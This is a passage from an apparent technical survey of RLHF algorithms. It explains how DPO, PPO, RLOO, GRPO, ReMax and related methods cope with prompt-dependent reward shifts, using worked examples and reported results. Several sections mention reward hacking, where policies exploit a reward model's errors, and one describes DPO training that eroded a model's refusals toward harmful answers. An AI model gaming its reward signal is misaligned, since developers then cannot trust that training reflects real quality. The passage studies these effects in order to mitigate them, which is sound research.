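| Win rate, per cent | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion | 6.9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, offline | 42.7 | 53.7 | 68.4 |
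| Iterative DPO | 47.2 | 63.1 | not tested |
| PPO | 51.7 | 67.4 | 77.6 |
| REBEL | 55.1 | 70.2 | 78.1 |

REBEL scored about 3 points higher than PPO at the two smaller sizes, with slightly more KL divergence from the supervised model. At the largest size it scored only 0.5 points higher, which is well within the variation between random seeds, and the PPO figure came from another group's experiment. REBEL also used less memory and time than PPO because it doesn't train a critic.

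Gao and colleagues compared PPO with iterative DPO at two model sizes, and PPO scored more than 4 points higher at both, even though only iterative DPO is shift-invariant. The other differences between the two methods therefore outweighed any harm the prompt shift did to PPO in these runs.

A second experiment comes closer to isolating the value of gap sizes. Gao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the best and worst of five responses to each prompt, as scored by a reward model. DPO received only the order of the two responses, while REBEL also received the gap between their scores. After one round, REBEL's win rate on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for response length, was 48.3 per cent, and DPO's was 44.9 per cent. Without that correction, the rates were almost equal, at 41.8 and 41.6 per cent.

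### Replacing the score with a pairwise judge

P3O, online DPO and REBEL all score each response separately with a reward model, then subtract one score from the other. Pairwise-RL, a method from ByteDance, removes these scores from the policy's reward. A language model reads a prompt with two responses and answers whether one is better. The probability it gives to "yes" or "no" is its judgement. Xu and colleagues, who developed the method, trained the model on about 262,000 human comparisons.

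During reinforcement learning, the judge compares each sampled response with a fixed anchor response for the same prompt, in both orders. The reward for PPO is the average probability that the sampled response wins. A response identical to the anchor therefore always gets 0.5. *Step 3.5 Flash* uses a similar reward.

This gives the reward a fixed meaning within each prompt, because a win probability of 0.5 always means that the judge considers the response as good as the anchor. But the level now depends on the quality of the anchor. Suppose for illustration that the judge's probabilities follow the Bradley-Terry model, with strengths of 1 for A and 0 for B:

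| Strength of anchor | Reward of A | Reward of B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

A stronger anchor lowers both rewards and shrinks the gap between them, so the rewards in the two rows aren't equivalent. Unlike a prompt shift, changing the anchor changes the best policy. With equal reference probabilities and β = 0.1, the best policy gives A a probability of 0.91 with the weak anchor and 0.67 with the strong one.

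Xu and colleagues regard the shrinking gap as useful because, once a policy clearly beats the anchor, further gains bring little extra reward, which reduces the incentive to exploit the judge's errors. They also found that uneven anchors cause problems. To generate each anchor, they sampled n responses from the supervised model and used an ordinary reward model to pick the best. A small model's average benchmark score rose from 39.2 with a single random sample as the anchor to 41.7 with the best of 30, then fell to 41.2 with the best of 50.

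Using the worst of five responses as the anchor gave 40.1, better than using a random sample, even though the worst of five is a worse response on average. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the quality of random anchors varying more from prompt to prompt, so that the same win probability means different things on different prompts. The difference is less than a point and they don't report how much results vary between runs, so this evidence is suggestive at most.

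Pairwise-RL keeps PPO's critic, which now predicts the chance that a response beats the anchor. Xu and colleagues got better results in five of six skill areas, by 2 to 3 points, when the critic's input included the anchor than when it didn't. However, the critic without the anchor also learned from a different reward, which came from an ordinary reward model trained to imitate the judge. They attribute the worse results to errors in that imitation.

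On an in-house model with 70 billion parameters, Pairwise-RL raised the average score on ByteDance's internal tests from 50.9 with ordinary PPO to 52.3. Results on public benchmarks were mixed. The score rose from 52.1 to 55.1 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, but fell from 47.4 to 45.9 on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench. The judge was more accurate than the ordinary reward model on two of three test sets, so some of the improvement may come from better judgements rather than from the pairwise reward.

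A pairwise judge can in principle represent circular preferences, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, which is impossible if each response has a single score. Comparing every response with one anchor loses this ability, because each response again gets a single number. *COMAL*, a method for such general preferences, treats alignment as a game between two policies and searches for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other.

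### When both responses become less probable

Learning from differences has a cost. DPO's loss depends on the probabilities of the two responses only through their ratio, so it doesn't determine how much probability the pair has in total. Suppose that the reference policy gives A 0.4, B 0.4 and a third response C 0.2, and that the training data contain only the comparison of A with B, which A won. These two policies have the same DPO loss of 0.22 at β = 1:

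- A 0.64, B 0.16 and C 0.20;
- A 0.20, B 0.05 and C 0.75.

In both cases, A is four times as probable as B. But in the second, the preferred response is half as probable as before, and most of the probability has gone to a response that nobody compared. The missing constant resembles a prompt shift, but it changes the policy because it applies only to the two compared responses rather than to every response.

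In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for the fall in the preferred response's probability. Their analysis covers a class of losses that includes DPO and REBEL. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that DPO reduced the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses on test prompts too, so the effect isn't limited to the training data.

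This happens because language models share parameters between responses. A model computes a score, called a logit, for each possible next token by taking the dot product of its internal state and that token's vector. Training the model to prefer one token to another moves the internal state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the other's. If the two vectors are similar, this may raise a third token's logit more than the preferred token's.

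As a simplified example, suppose each token's vector is a single number: −1 for "No", −2 for "Never" and +1 for "Yes". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the state in the direction −1 − (−2) = +1. Moving it one unit changes the three logits by −1, −2 and +1, so probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 become 0.70, 0.01 and 0.29. "No" is now more likely relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" has gained far more.

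Razin and colleagues observed this in real models. They trained each model with DPO on a single prompt that asked whether it agreed with a statement, with one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. The fall can also be harmless. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to variants such as lowercase "yes".

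The effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. Probability had moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers.

### Proposed remedies

One remedy is to remove the pairs that cause the problem. Razin and colleagues score each pair by how similar its two responses are in the model's internal states. They add up the states over the tokens of each response, take the dot product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the preferred response's sum. Pairs with high scores are likely to lower the preferred response's probability. Filtering them out prevented the drop in refusals and worked better than adding a supervised loss that directly raises the preferred response's probability. *ComPO* also links the problem to pairs whose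 responses have similar probabilities, and proposes a different optimisation method based on comparisons.

Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, keep the pairs and add a penalty for changing their total probability:

λ × [ log( (π(y+) + π(y−)) / (π_ref(y+) + π_ref(y−)) ) ]².

In the example with three responses, the first policy keeps the pair's total at 0.8 and has no penalty. The second lowers the total to 0.25 and has a penalty of 1.35λ, so the two policies no longer have the same loss.

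For long responses, a small change in each token's probability would greatly change the pair's total probability. Im and colleagues therefore replace each response's probability with its geometric average per token, π(y)^(1/length), in both the penalty and the DPO loss. The penalty then preserves the pair's actual total probability only roughly, because it uses the sum of these averages instead.

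They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the penalised version kept the probability of the chosen responses about the same throughout training. The table gives the length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 and how much the average score on seven knowledge and reasoning benchmarks changed after training.

| Model | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, with penalty | Benchmark change, DPO | Benchmark change, with penalty |
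|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 21.7 | 25.0 | −3.3 | +3.0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 23.7 | 25.5 | −2.8 | −1.0 |
| OLMo-7B-SFT | 9.0 | 9.9 | −1.6 | +0.7 |

The improvement is consistent for DPO, though modest on AlpacaEval. The Llama model's relative gain is given as more than 20 per cent in the abstract, but it is 15 per cent when calculated from the reported scores. An ablation with λ = 0 indicates that the penalty improves results beyond the effect of averaging per token. Results were mixed when Im and colleagues added the same penalty to SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference policy. The penalty lowered the Llama model's win rate from 26.7 to 25.5, and the OLMo model's benchmark scores fell by 4.8 points with the penalty, compared with 0.7 without it.

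Their analysis also helps explain why DPO can improve a model while making good responses less probable. Much of the fall in probability came from a few tokens per response. Under DPO, most tokens' log-probabilities changed by less than 2.5, but the largest fall within a response was typically around 10. One such token is enough to make the whole response very improbable, even if the model's behaviour has hardly changed at most other tokens.

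Im and colleagues note that their penalty doesn't carry over to online training. New samples should provide some protection there, because a response that gains probability by accident will start to appear in the policy's samples. In the example with three responses, an online method would soon sample C and compare it with A. If the reward model scores C correctly, later updates will lower its probability again.

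## How do methods that sample several responses per prompt cancel it, and which do so only in part?

P3O subtracts the score of one response from the score of another response to the same prompt. With more than two responses, an algorithm can subtract the average score of several others from each response's score. All these scores contain the same prompt shift, so the subtraction removes it without a critic.

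### Averaging the other responses

REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) samples K responses to a prompt. Its baseline for each response is the average reward of the other K − 1:

advantage of y_k = r(y_k) − (sum of the other rewards)/(K − 1).

Lambert explains that leaving out the response's own reward makes the baseline independent of that response, so the update is still correct on average. He also shows that the formula is easy to compute because it equals the reward minus the group mean, multiplied by K/(K − 1).

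If four responses have rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 2, the group mean is 0.75, and subtracting it leaves 0.25, −0.75, −0.75 and 1.25. RLOO multiplies these by 4/3, giving advantages of 0.33, −1, −1 and 1.67. Adding 10 to every reward also raises the group mean by 10, to 10.75, so all four advantages stay the same.

With two responses, RLOO's update is the same as P3O's before clipping. With more, it is the average of the pairwise updates over every pair in the group. Four responses contain six pairs, and averaging over all six makes better use of the responses than splitting them into two separate pairs. In the running example, where A and B have rewards of 1 and 0 and a probability of 0.5 each, the update from a group of four has a standard deviation of 0.10, compared with 0.18 for the average of two separate pairs. Neither standard deviation depends on the reward level.

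### Using the greedy response

Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ReMax*, propose a method that needs only one sampled response per prompt. Its baseline is the reward of the greedy response, which the policy produces by choosing the most probable token at every step, as the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) explains. The advantage is

r(x, y) − r(x, y_greedy).

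The greedy response depends on the prompt and the policy but not on the sampled response, so its reward is a valid baseline. That reward includes the whole prompt shift, so subtracting it removes the shift. However, the greedy response's reward may be far from the average reward, which leaves some noise in the updates.

For example, suppose the policy gives A a probability of 0.73. The greedy response is A, so the baseline is 1 and samples of A produce no update. Samples of B have an advantage of −1 and produce an update of 0.73 towards A. They occur 27 per cent of the time, so the average update is 0.20, which is the true slope. If the rewards are 11 and 10 instead, the baseline is 11 and the updates are unchanged.

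### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath*, also samples a group of G responses. Its advantage is

(r(x, y) − group mean)/(group standard deviation).

The rewards 1, 0, 0 and 2 have a standard deviation of 0.83, so the advantages are 0.30, −0.90, −0.90 and 1.51. Adding 10 to every reward doesn't change the standard deviation or any reward's difference from the mean, so GRPO is shift-invariant. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping and normally adds the KL penalty to the loss as a separate term, whereas RLOO subtracts the penalty from each response's reward.

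The division also makes the advantages independent of each prompt's scale. Rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 2 give the same advantages as rewards of 10, 0, 0 and 20. This would help if the scale of a reward model's scores varied between prompts for no good reason. But the size of a gap also reflects how reliably one response beats another.

The division discards this information. Rewards of 1.01, 1.00, 1.00 and 1.02 also give advantages of 0.30, −0.90, −0.90 and 1.51. If the reward model can't reliably detect a difference of 0.01, the policy learns as much from the reward model's errors on this prompt as from real differences in quality on others.

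When a group's rewards are nearly equal, dividing by their standard deviation amplifies small differences to normal size. But in a group of G responses, no advantage can exceed √(G − 1) in size, which is 1.73 for a group of four. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore overstate the problem in *REINFORCE++* when they warn that the advantages "explode" in this case.

### The critique behind Dr. GRPO

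In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) criticise dividing by the standard deviation because it gives questions different weights, which they call a difficulty bias. They study mathematics problems with rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The standard deviation is small when nearly all answers to a question are correct or nearly all are wrong, so dividing by it raises the weight of very easy and very hard questions.

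The next table shows the effect for two groups of eight responses.

| Correct and wrong answers | Standard deviation | Average size of advantage, undivided | Average size of advantage, divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 7 and 1 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.66 |

*What Broke & Why* (2026) uses the 7–1 split as its example and claims that lopsided groups get larger advantages than evenly split ones. The single wrong answer does get an advantage of larger magnitude, −2.65, but the group as a whole does not. Dividing by the standard deviation raises the lopsided group's total weight from 44 to 66 per cent of the even group's.

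Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that for right-or-wrong rewards the size of the training update is exactly the standard deviation of the group's rewards, σ. In a simple case, one parameter θ sets the probability of a correct answer, sigmoid(θ). For large groups, the average update is then σ² without dividing by σ, and σ with the division. Even with the division, the update is largest for a question answered correctly half the time.

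Liu, Chen and colleagues also identify a length bias. GRPO divides each response's loss by its number of tokens, so a long wrong answer gets a smaller penalty per token than a short one. Their alternative, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), removes both this division and the division by the group's standard deviation. Its advantage is the reward minus the group mean, which equals RLOO's advantage multiplied by (G − 1)/G.

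In experiments, Dr. GRPO maintained reasoning performance while using fewer tokens. However, the rewards came from an automatic checker and there was no KL penalty, so these results don't show how the change affects training with a learned reward model. Lambert also points out that removing the standard deviation lowers the weight of hard questions that only one or two responses answer correctly, and these may be the most useful to learn from.

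DAPO, another variant, keeps the division but discards groups whose rewards are all equal. It remains shift-invariant, since a shift doesn't affect whether rewards are equal. With a learned reward model this filter would rarely discard anything, because two different responses seldom get exactly the same score.

### The policy that GRPO leads to

Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, work out which policy GRPO would eventually reach. They look for stationary policies, which further training doesn't change, and they ignore clipping. For every response that the policy can produce, such a policy satisfies

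π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x)/(1 − A(y)/β),

where A(y) is the average advantage of y when the rest of the group comes from π. Under the standard objective, the best policy instead multiplies π_ref by e^(r/β) and rescales.

Two features of GRPO cause the difference. One is its KL penalty: for samples from the current policy, the gradient of GRPO's KL estimate matches that of KL(π_ref ‖ π) instead of KL(π ‖ π_ref).

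The other is the division by the standard deviation. In a large group, A(y) is (r(x, y) − average reward)/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards for one prompt. As a result, β appears in the formula only as βσ, which Vojnovic and Yun interpret as the effective KL weight. Each prompt has its own σ, so each has its own effective KL weight. As the policy concentrates on one response, σ shrinks and the penalty matters less.

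Their formulas give the following probabilities for the better of two responses, with equal reference probabilities, β = 1 and large groups.

| Objective | Reward gap of 0.1 | Gap of 1 | Gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| GRPO | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Adding a prompt shift changes none of these numbers. But when GRPO divides by the standard deviation, it moves the policy equally far whether the reward gap is negligible or large. In a group of two, the better response always gets an advantage of 1 and the worse one gets −1, so GRPO uses only their order. The probability in the last row would then be 0.71 for every gap.

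Smaller values of β make the difference larger. Vojnovic and Yun mention 0.04 as the default in Hugging Face's TRL library. At this setting with large groups, GRPO's stationary policy gives the better of two responses a probability of at least 0.998, no matter how small the reward gap or how rarely the reference policy produced that response, provided it sometimes did. With a reward gap of 0.01 and equal reference probabilities, the standard objective gives the better response a probability of 0.56.

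These figures assume two possible responses and noiseless rewards, and real training usually stops long before the policy becomes stationary. They show the direction in which GRPO pushes a policy, not where a particular run will end.

Vojnovic and Yun find that, without the division, the reward part of the objective becomes the ordinary expected reward multiplied by 1 − 1/G, plus a term that doesn't depend on the policy being trained. Changing the penalty to the usual KL divergence as well makes the objective closely resemble the standard one. The factor of 1 − 1/G, which RLOO's correction removes, has the same effect as multiplying β by G/(G − 1), or about 1.14 for a group of eight.

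### Averages over all prompts

Some methods compute a single baseline for all prompts. Lambert describes the average reward in a batch, or a moving average over recent batches, as the simplest kind of baseline. This removes only the average of the prompt shifts, so each prompt's rewards still include the difference between its own shift and that average.

A moving average may also take time to remove a constant added to all rewards. Suppose the constant is 10, and the moving average starts at zero and moves a tenth of the way towards the current batch mean with each batch. After 10 batches, 3.5 of the constant remains in the advantages, and after 20 batches, 1.2 remains.

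REINFORCE++ whitens across all prompts in the batch. Its simplest form samples one response per prompt and subtracts the KL penalty from the reward before whitening. As the earlier whitening example showed, this leaves differences between prompts in place and shrinks the gaps within each prompt. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the mean and standard deviation are noisy in small batches.

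Hu and colleagues argue that batch whitening is effectively unbiased for large batches, because the batch mean and standard deviation approach constants. Their derivation assumes that all the rewards share one true baseline, which holds for responses to the same prompt but not for a batch with 1,024 different prompts. The mean of such a batch approaches the average of the prompts' baselines, so each response's advantage still includes the difference between its prompt's baseline and that average, however large the batch. This difference adds noise but no bias when the responses are sampled from the current policy.

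They also object that group baselines reward a response for scoring higher than other responses to the same prompt, rather than for being "globally good". But the policy doesn't choose its prompts, so it can raise its expected reward only by making better responses to each prompt more probable, and those are the responses a group baseline compares.

A second version of REINFORCE++ samples several responses per prompt, subtracts the group mean from each reward, and then whitens across the batch. This version is shift-invariant. For example, rewards of 6 and 5 for one prompt and −4 and −5 for another become 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −0.5 after the subtraction, then 1, −1, 1 and −1 after whitening.

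Unlike GRPO, it also preserves the relative size of reward gaps on different prompts. Suppose that after subtracting the group means, one prompt's responses have rewards of 0.5 and −0.5 and another's have 0.05 and −0.05. GRPO turns both pairs into 1 and −1. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation gives 1.41 and −1.41 for the first prompt and 0.14 and −0.14 for the second. The KL penalty is a separate loss term in this version, so its effective weight still varies with the batch's standard deviation, but it is the same for all prompts in a batch.

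### Remembering each prompt's reward level

A method that samples one response per prompt can still use a baseline for each prompt by storing an estimate of the prompt's average reward and updating it whenever the prompt comes up again. This baseline removes only as much of the shift as the estimate already includes. Suppose a prompt has a shift of 10, its estimate starts at zero, and each visit moves the estimate halfway to the new reward. The first policy update contains the whole shift, the second contains 5, and the third contains 2.5.

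If training uses each prompt only once, there are no earlier rewards to average. The developer could sample several responses from the starting policy before training begins and use their average reward as the first estimate, which would include the whole shift. The estimate would then need to change only as the policy improves. But this again requires sampling several responses per prompt. Predicting the average from the prompt's text takes less compute but is less accurate, as Hasanaliyev and colleagues' results on new prompts show.

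### Changing the scores before subtraction

Sampling several responses per prompt doesn't fully cancel the offset if an earlier step has changed the scores in a way that depends on their level. Clipping is one such step. Another is used in GRPOVI, a version of GRPO that Yang, Gu and colleagues (2025) propose in *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase*. This step spreads out each group's scores as far as possible while preserving their average and order and keeping them between fixed limits. The method builds on a theoretical result that training is slow when a policy's responses to the same prompt have similar rewards.

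The fixed limits break the shift invariance. Suppose they are 0 and 12, and all four responses in the group are equally probable. Rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 2 become 0, 0, 0 and 3. After a shift of 10, rewards of 11, 10, 10 and 12 become 12, 12, 7 and 12. Subtracting the group mean then leaves

- −0.75, −0.75, −0.75 and 2.25 for the original rewards;
- 1.25, 1.25, −3.75 and 1.25 for the shifted rewards.

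In the first case, training makes only the best response more probable, but in the second it also raises the probability of one of the two worst. Limits that moved with each prompt's shift would avoid this problem.

### Comparisons in training

To compare several of these methods, Hu and colleagues trained a Bradley-Terry reward model on about 700,000 human preference pairs, then used it to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 20,000 prompts. The table gives the results on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult chat prompts.

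| Method | Responses per prompt | Score | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 4 | 46.8 | 860 |
| REINFORCE++, batch whitening only | 1 | 46.7 | 832 |
| ReMax | 1, plus the greedy response | 45.1 | 805 |
| RLOO | 4 | 44.6 | 866 |

REINFORCE++ is the only one of the four that doesn't remove prompt shifts, yet it scored almost as high as GRPO and higher than the other two. This suggests that the shifts in this reward model did little harm, at least with batch whitening. That is plausible given the between-prompt variance shares that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured in other reward models. With shares of that size, whitening would shrink the reward gaps between responses to the same prompt by only a fifth to two-fifths.

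But we can't tell from this comparison how much a per-prompt baseline helps. Hu and colleagues were testing their own method, the number of responses per prompt varied, and they give no error ranges. The largest difference in the table, 2.2 points, is between GRPO and RLOO, which are both shift-invariant, so other details of the algorithms, or chance, mattered at least as much as the shift. A cleaner test would run one algorithm on the same groups of responses, with and without subtracting the group mean.

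GRPO's reward and KL divergence both rose quickly in these runs. Hu and colleagues interpret this as exploitation of the reward model's errors, but a difference in the effective KL weight could also explain it. GRPO divides only the reward by the group's standard deviation, whereas REINFORCE++ subtracts the KL penalty from the reward before dividing, which scales both.

Most other comparisons use mathematics problems with automatically checked answers and mainly test the choice of standard deviation. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on batches of 128 problems with eight responses each. For the base models, subtracting the group mean and dividing by the batch's standard deviation worked better than dividing by the group's. In a separate test, nearly all the rewards on easy problems had become equal, so removing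 the standard deviation from batch normalisation made training more stable. It made little difference on hard problems.

Hu and colleagues found a similar result when training a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems with Python. The version of REINFORCE++ that subtracts the group mean averaged 24.1 per cent on five sets of competition problems, compared with 22.6 for GRPO and 21.9 for PPO. But it also used a different formula for the KL penalty. Hu and colleagues cite *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* as independent support, although the two papers share an author.

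*Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on a reasoning model, compared normalising GRPO's advantages within a group, within a minibatch and not at all, and found no significant difference in performance or in how response length grew. None of these mathematics experiments tests prompt shifts in a learned reward model, because their rewards come from a checker that gives a correct answer the same reward on every problem.

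### Selecting the best response

Best-of-n sampling generates n responses to a prompt and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, without updating the policy. The choice is shift-invariant because adding the same amount to all n scores doesn't change which one is highest.

The choice depends only on the order of the scores. In the running example, best-of-2 returns A 75 per cent of the time and best-of-4 does so 94 per cent of the time, however large the gap between A and B. If no two responses have equal scores and each is individually rare, the selected responses have a KL divergence from the original policy of about

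log n − (n − 1)/n,

which is 0.64 for n = 4 and 1.84 for n = 16. Under the standard objective, the policy moves further when the gaps are large, but here n alone sets the distance. The main cost is generating n responses for every answer that a user receives.

Developers can also train on the selected responses. If they keep the best responses to each prompt, prompt shifts don't affect the selection, for the same reason. However, this method keeps some responses even when all the responses to a prompt are poor. Pooling the responses to all prompts and keeping the highest-scoring ones can avoid this if the reward levels are informative, as they were on HelpSteer, but the selection then depends on the prompt shifts.

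### Testing each method

The final table shows how replacing r(x, y) with r(x, y) + c(x) affects each method. "Yes" means the method makes the same update or selection from the same responses. A global constant is a shift that is the same for every prompt.

| Method | Where the reward enters | Unchanged by a global constant? | Unchanged by a prompt shift? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE without a baseline | Directly, as the weight of the update | No | No | Noisy updates |
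| REINFORCE with a global mean | Minus the average over all prompts | Yes with the batch mean; gradually with a moving average | No | Noise from differences between prompts |
| REINFORCE++, batch whitening only | Whitened across prompts | Yes | No | Smaller gaps within prompts |
| REINFORCE++, group mean first | Minus the group mean, then whitened | Yes | Yes | Several responses per prompt; KL weight varies between batches |
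| PPO | Minus the critic's predictions | Once the critic has learned it | Only as far as the critic predicts it | Another large network |
| RLOO | Minus the average of the other responses | Yes | Yes | Several responses per prompt |
| GRPO | Minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation | Yes | Yes | Several responses per prompt; a different objective |
| Dr. GRPO | Minus the group mean | Yes | Yes | Several responses per prompt; slightly smaller updates |
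| ReMax | Minus the greedy response's reward | Yes | Yes | An extra response used only as a baseline |
| P3O | Difference between two rewards | Yes | Yes | Two responses per prompt; equal credit for every token |
| Online DPO | Probability of the preference label | Yes | Yes | Two responses per prompt; little distinction between large gaps |
| REBEL | Target for a difference in log-probability ratios | Yes | Yes | Two responses per prompt; no fixed limit on distance from the starting policy |
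| Best-of-n | Order of responses to one prompt | Yes | Yes | n responses for every answer; ignores the size of gaps |
| Per-prompt filtering | Order of responses to one prompt | Yes | Yes | Keeps responses even to prompts where all are poor |
| Pooled filtering | Order of responses to all prompts | Yes for a fixed share; no for a fixed threshold | No | Relies on the reward model's levels |

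## Which uses of reward scores fail without a common zero point?

Subtracting a per-prompt baseline removes a prompt shift as long as the shift still adds the same amount to the reward of every response to that prompt. Some methods change the scores before subtracting the baseline, for example by taking the lowest of several scores or replacing some of them with a fixed number. The shift can then change the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, or even their order, and subtracting an average afterwards can't undo this.

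### Combining several reward models

Developers sometimes score each response with several reward models, called an ensemble, so that one model's mistake does less damage. A cautious way to combine the scores is to take the lowest, because a bad response then gets a high reward only if every model overrates it. The table shows what happens when two models disagree about A and B.

| Scores of A and B | Original | After adding 20 to Model 2 |
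|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 11 and 10 | 11 and 10 |
| Model 2 | 0 and 3 | 20 and 23 |
| Minimum | 0 and 3 | 11 and 10 |
| Mean | 5.5 and 6.5 | 15.5 and 16.5 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 0 and 3 | 11 and 10 |

Model 2 still scores B higher than A after 20 is added to both of its scores, but A now has the higher minimum instead of B. When the models' levels are far apart, the minimum is always the score from the model with the lowest level, which may be a different model for each prompt.

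B's mean score is 1 higher than the other response's in both columns. Shifting one model's scores by a constant changes every response's mean by the same amount, so a baseline removes the shift as it would an ordinary prompt shift. With the minimum, subtracting the average of the two combined scores gives −1.5 and 1.5 in one case and 0.5 and −0.5 in the other, so the ranking still reverses. Removing the shift would require subtracting each model's own average before taking the minimum.

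For two models, the mean minus the standard deviation equals the minimum. For larger ensembles, this score still depends on the models' levels, because the standard deviation includes the differences between those levels. The median also depends on the levels. If a third model scores A and B at 31 and 30, the medians are 11 and 10, so A wins. Adding 20 to Model 2's scores changes the medians to 20 and 23, so B wins, although two of the three models prefer A.

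Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) raised this problem in *Helping or Herding?*, which studies whether ensembles of reward models prevent reward hacking, in which a policy earns high scores by exploiting a reward model's errors. Reward models that differed only in their random seeds were about equally accurate on familiar responses but disagreed about the outputs of trained policies, so the researchers wanted a rule that lowers the reward when models disagree. They point out that the median and minimum are "meaningless" if each model has its own prompt shift, so they added a term to the training loss that pulls the scores towards zero. Models trained on judgements of single responses, such as whether a summary is factually consistent with its source, didn't need this correction.

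Once the levels were corrected, the choice of rule made little difference. The mean was usually the best or close to it, though the more cautious rules did slightly better for smaller models on one summarisation task. On that task, best-of-n summaries chosen by the mean of five 3-billion-parameter models beat the supervised model's 90 per cent of the time, compared with 85.3 per cent for those chosen by a single model. These results suggest that developers lose little by using the mean, which needs no common zero point, but they don't show how much uncorrected levels would harm the minimum.

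### Maximising the worst of several objectives

Levels also matter when one policy has to satisfy several objectives, such as helpfulness and conciseness. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, describe a method called MaxMin-RLHF, which looks for the policy that maximises

the lowest of the objectives' expected rewards − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The method averages each objective's reward over prompts before it takes the minimum. Prompt-dependent shifts in an objective's reward therefore matter only through their average, but that average can determine which objective the policy is trained to improve.

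Suppose Models 1 and 2 represent two objectives, with equal reference probabilities and β = 1. With the original scores, Model 2's expected reward is always lower than Model 1's, so the best policy depends only on Model 2 and gives A a probability of 0.05. If we add 20 to Model 2's scores, the best policy depends only on Model 1, and A's probability rises to 0.73.

Wang, Gui and colleagues warn that the best policy will depend largely on one objective if that objective gives every response a lower reward than the others do. To prevent this, they apply Rafailov and colleagues' normalising operator to each objective. The scores become 0.38 and −0.62 for Model 1, and −2.36 and 0.64 for Model 2, whether or not the 20 is added. Neither model now gives both responses a lower score than the other does. After normalising, no model can score every response lower than another model does, because each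 normalised reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio of a policy's probability to the reference probability. Each policy's probabilities add up to 1, so one policy's can't all be lower than another's.

The best policy now gives A a probability of 0.32, at which both objectives have the same expected reward. But this compromise depends on a zero point that comes from β and the reference policy, so it may not satisfy both objectives equally well in any other sense.

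Subtracting a baseline in the policy update doesn't solve the problem, because the average rewards have already determined which objective to improve. Adding the objectives with fixed weights avoids the problem, because their shifts then add up to a single shift for each prompt.

### Sigmoid and log-sigmoid transformations

Very high scores are often errors in the reward model, so some developers transform the scores to make further gains count for less. The sigmoid flattens at both ends, while its logarithm, the log-sigmoid, flattens only at the top. The table shows what each does to a gap of 1 between two scores.

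| Scores | Gap after sigmoid | Gap after log-sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| −4.5 and −5.5 | 0.007 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 and −0.5 | 0.245 | 0.50 |
| 5.5 and 4.5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

How much the policy learns from a prompt therefore depends on an arbitrary reward level. With a sigmoid applied to the scores, equal reference probabilities and β = 0.1, the best policy gives the better response a probability of 0.92 in the middle row and 0.52 in the other two.

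Subtracting a baseline after the sigmoid leaves advantages of only 0.0035 and −0.0035 in the last row. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, would restore them to 1 and −1, but it can't fully correct the advantages in larger groups because the sigmoid also changes the relative spacing of the scores. For example, scores of −1, 0 and 1 passed through the sigmoid give GRPO advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Adding 5 to every score before the sigmoid changes the advantages to −1.36, 0.36 and 1.00, so training now makes the middle response more probable.

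Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, note that any non-linear transformation is sensitive to the prompt shift. They therefore subtract the reward of a reference response to the same prompt first:

u(x, y) = log sigmoid(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)).

The shift appears in both r and r_ref, so it cancels in r − r_ref. The formula follows from defining a good response as one that people would prefer to the reference. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response is good with probability sigmoid(r − r_ref). If the aim is to weight each response's probability under the reference policy by the probability that it is good, this determines u. The best policy under the KL penalty multiplies the reference policy's probability by e^(u/β), so at β = 1, u must be log sigmoid(r − r_ref).

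The experiments used a stock refusal as the reference for harmlessness. For helpfulness, they used the estimated 85th percentile of the rewards of the supervised model's responses to each prompt. Models trained with PPO on the transformed reward beat the supervised model more often than those trained on the raw reward at every level of KL divergence.

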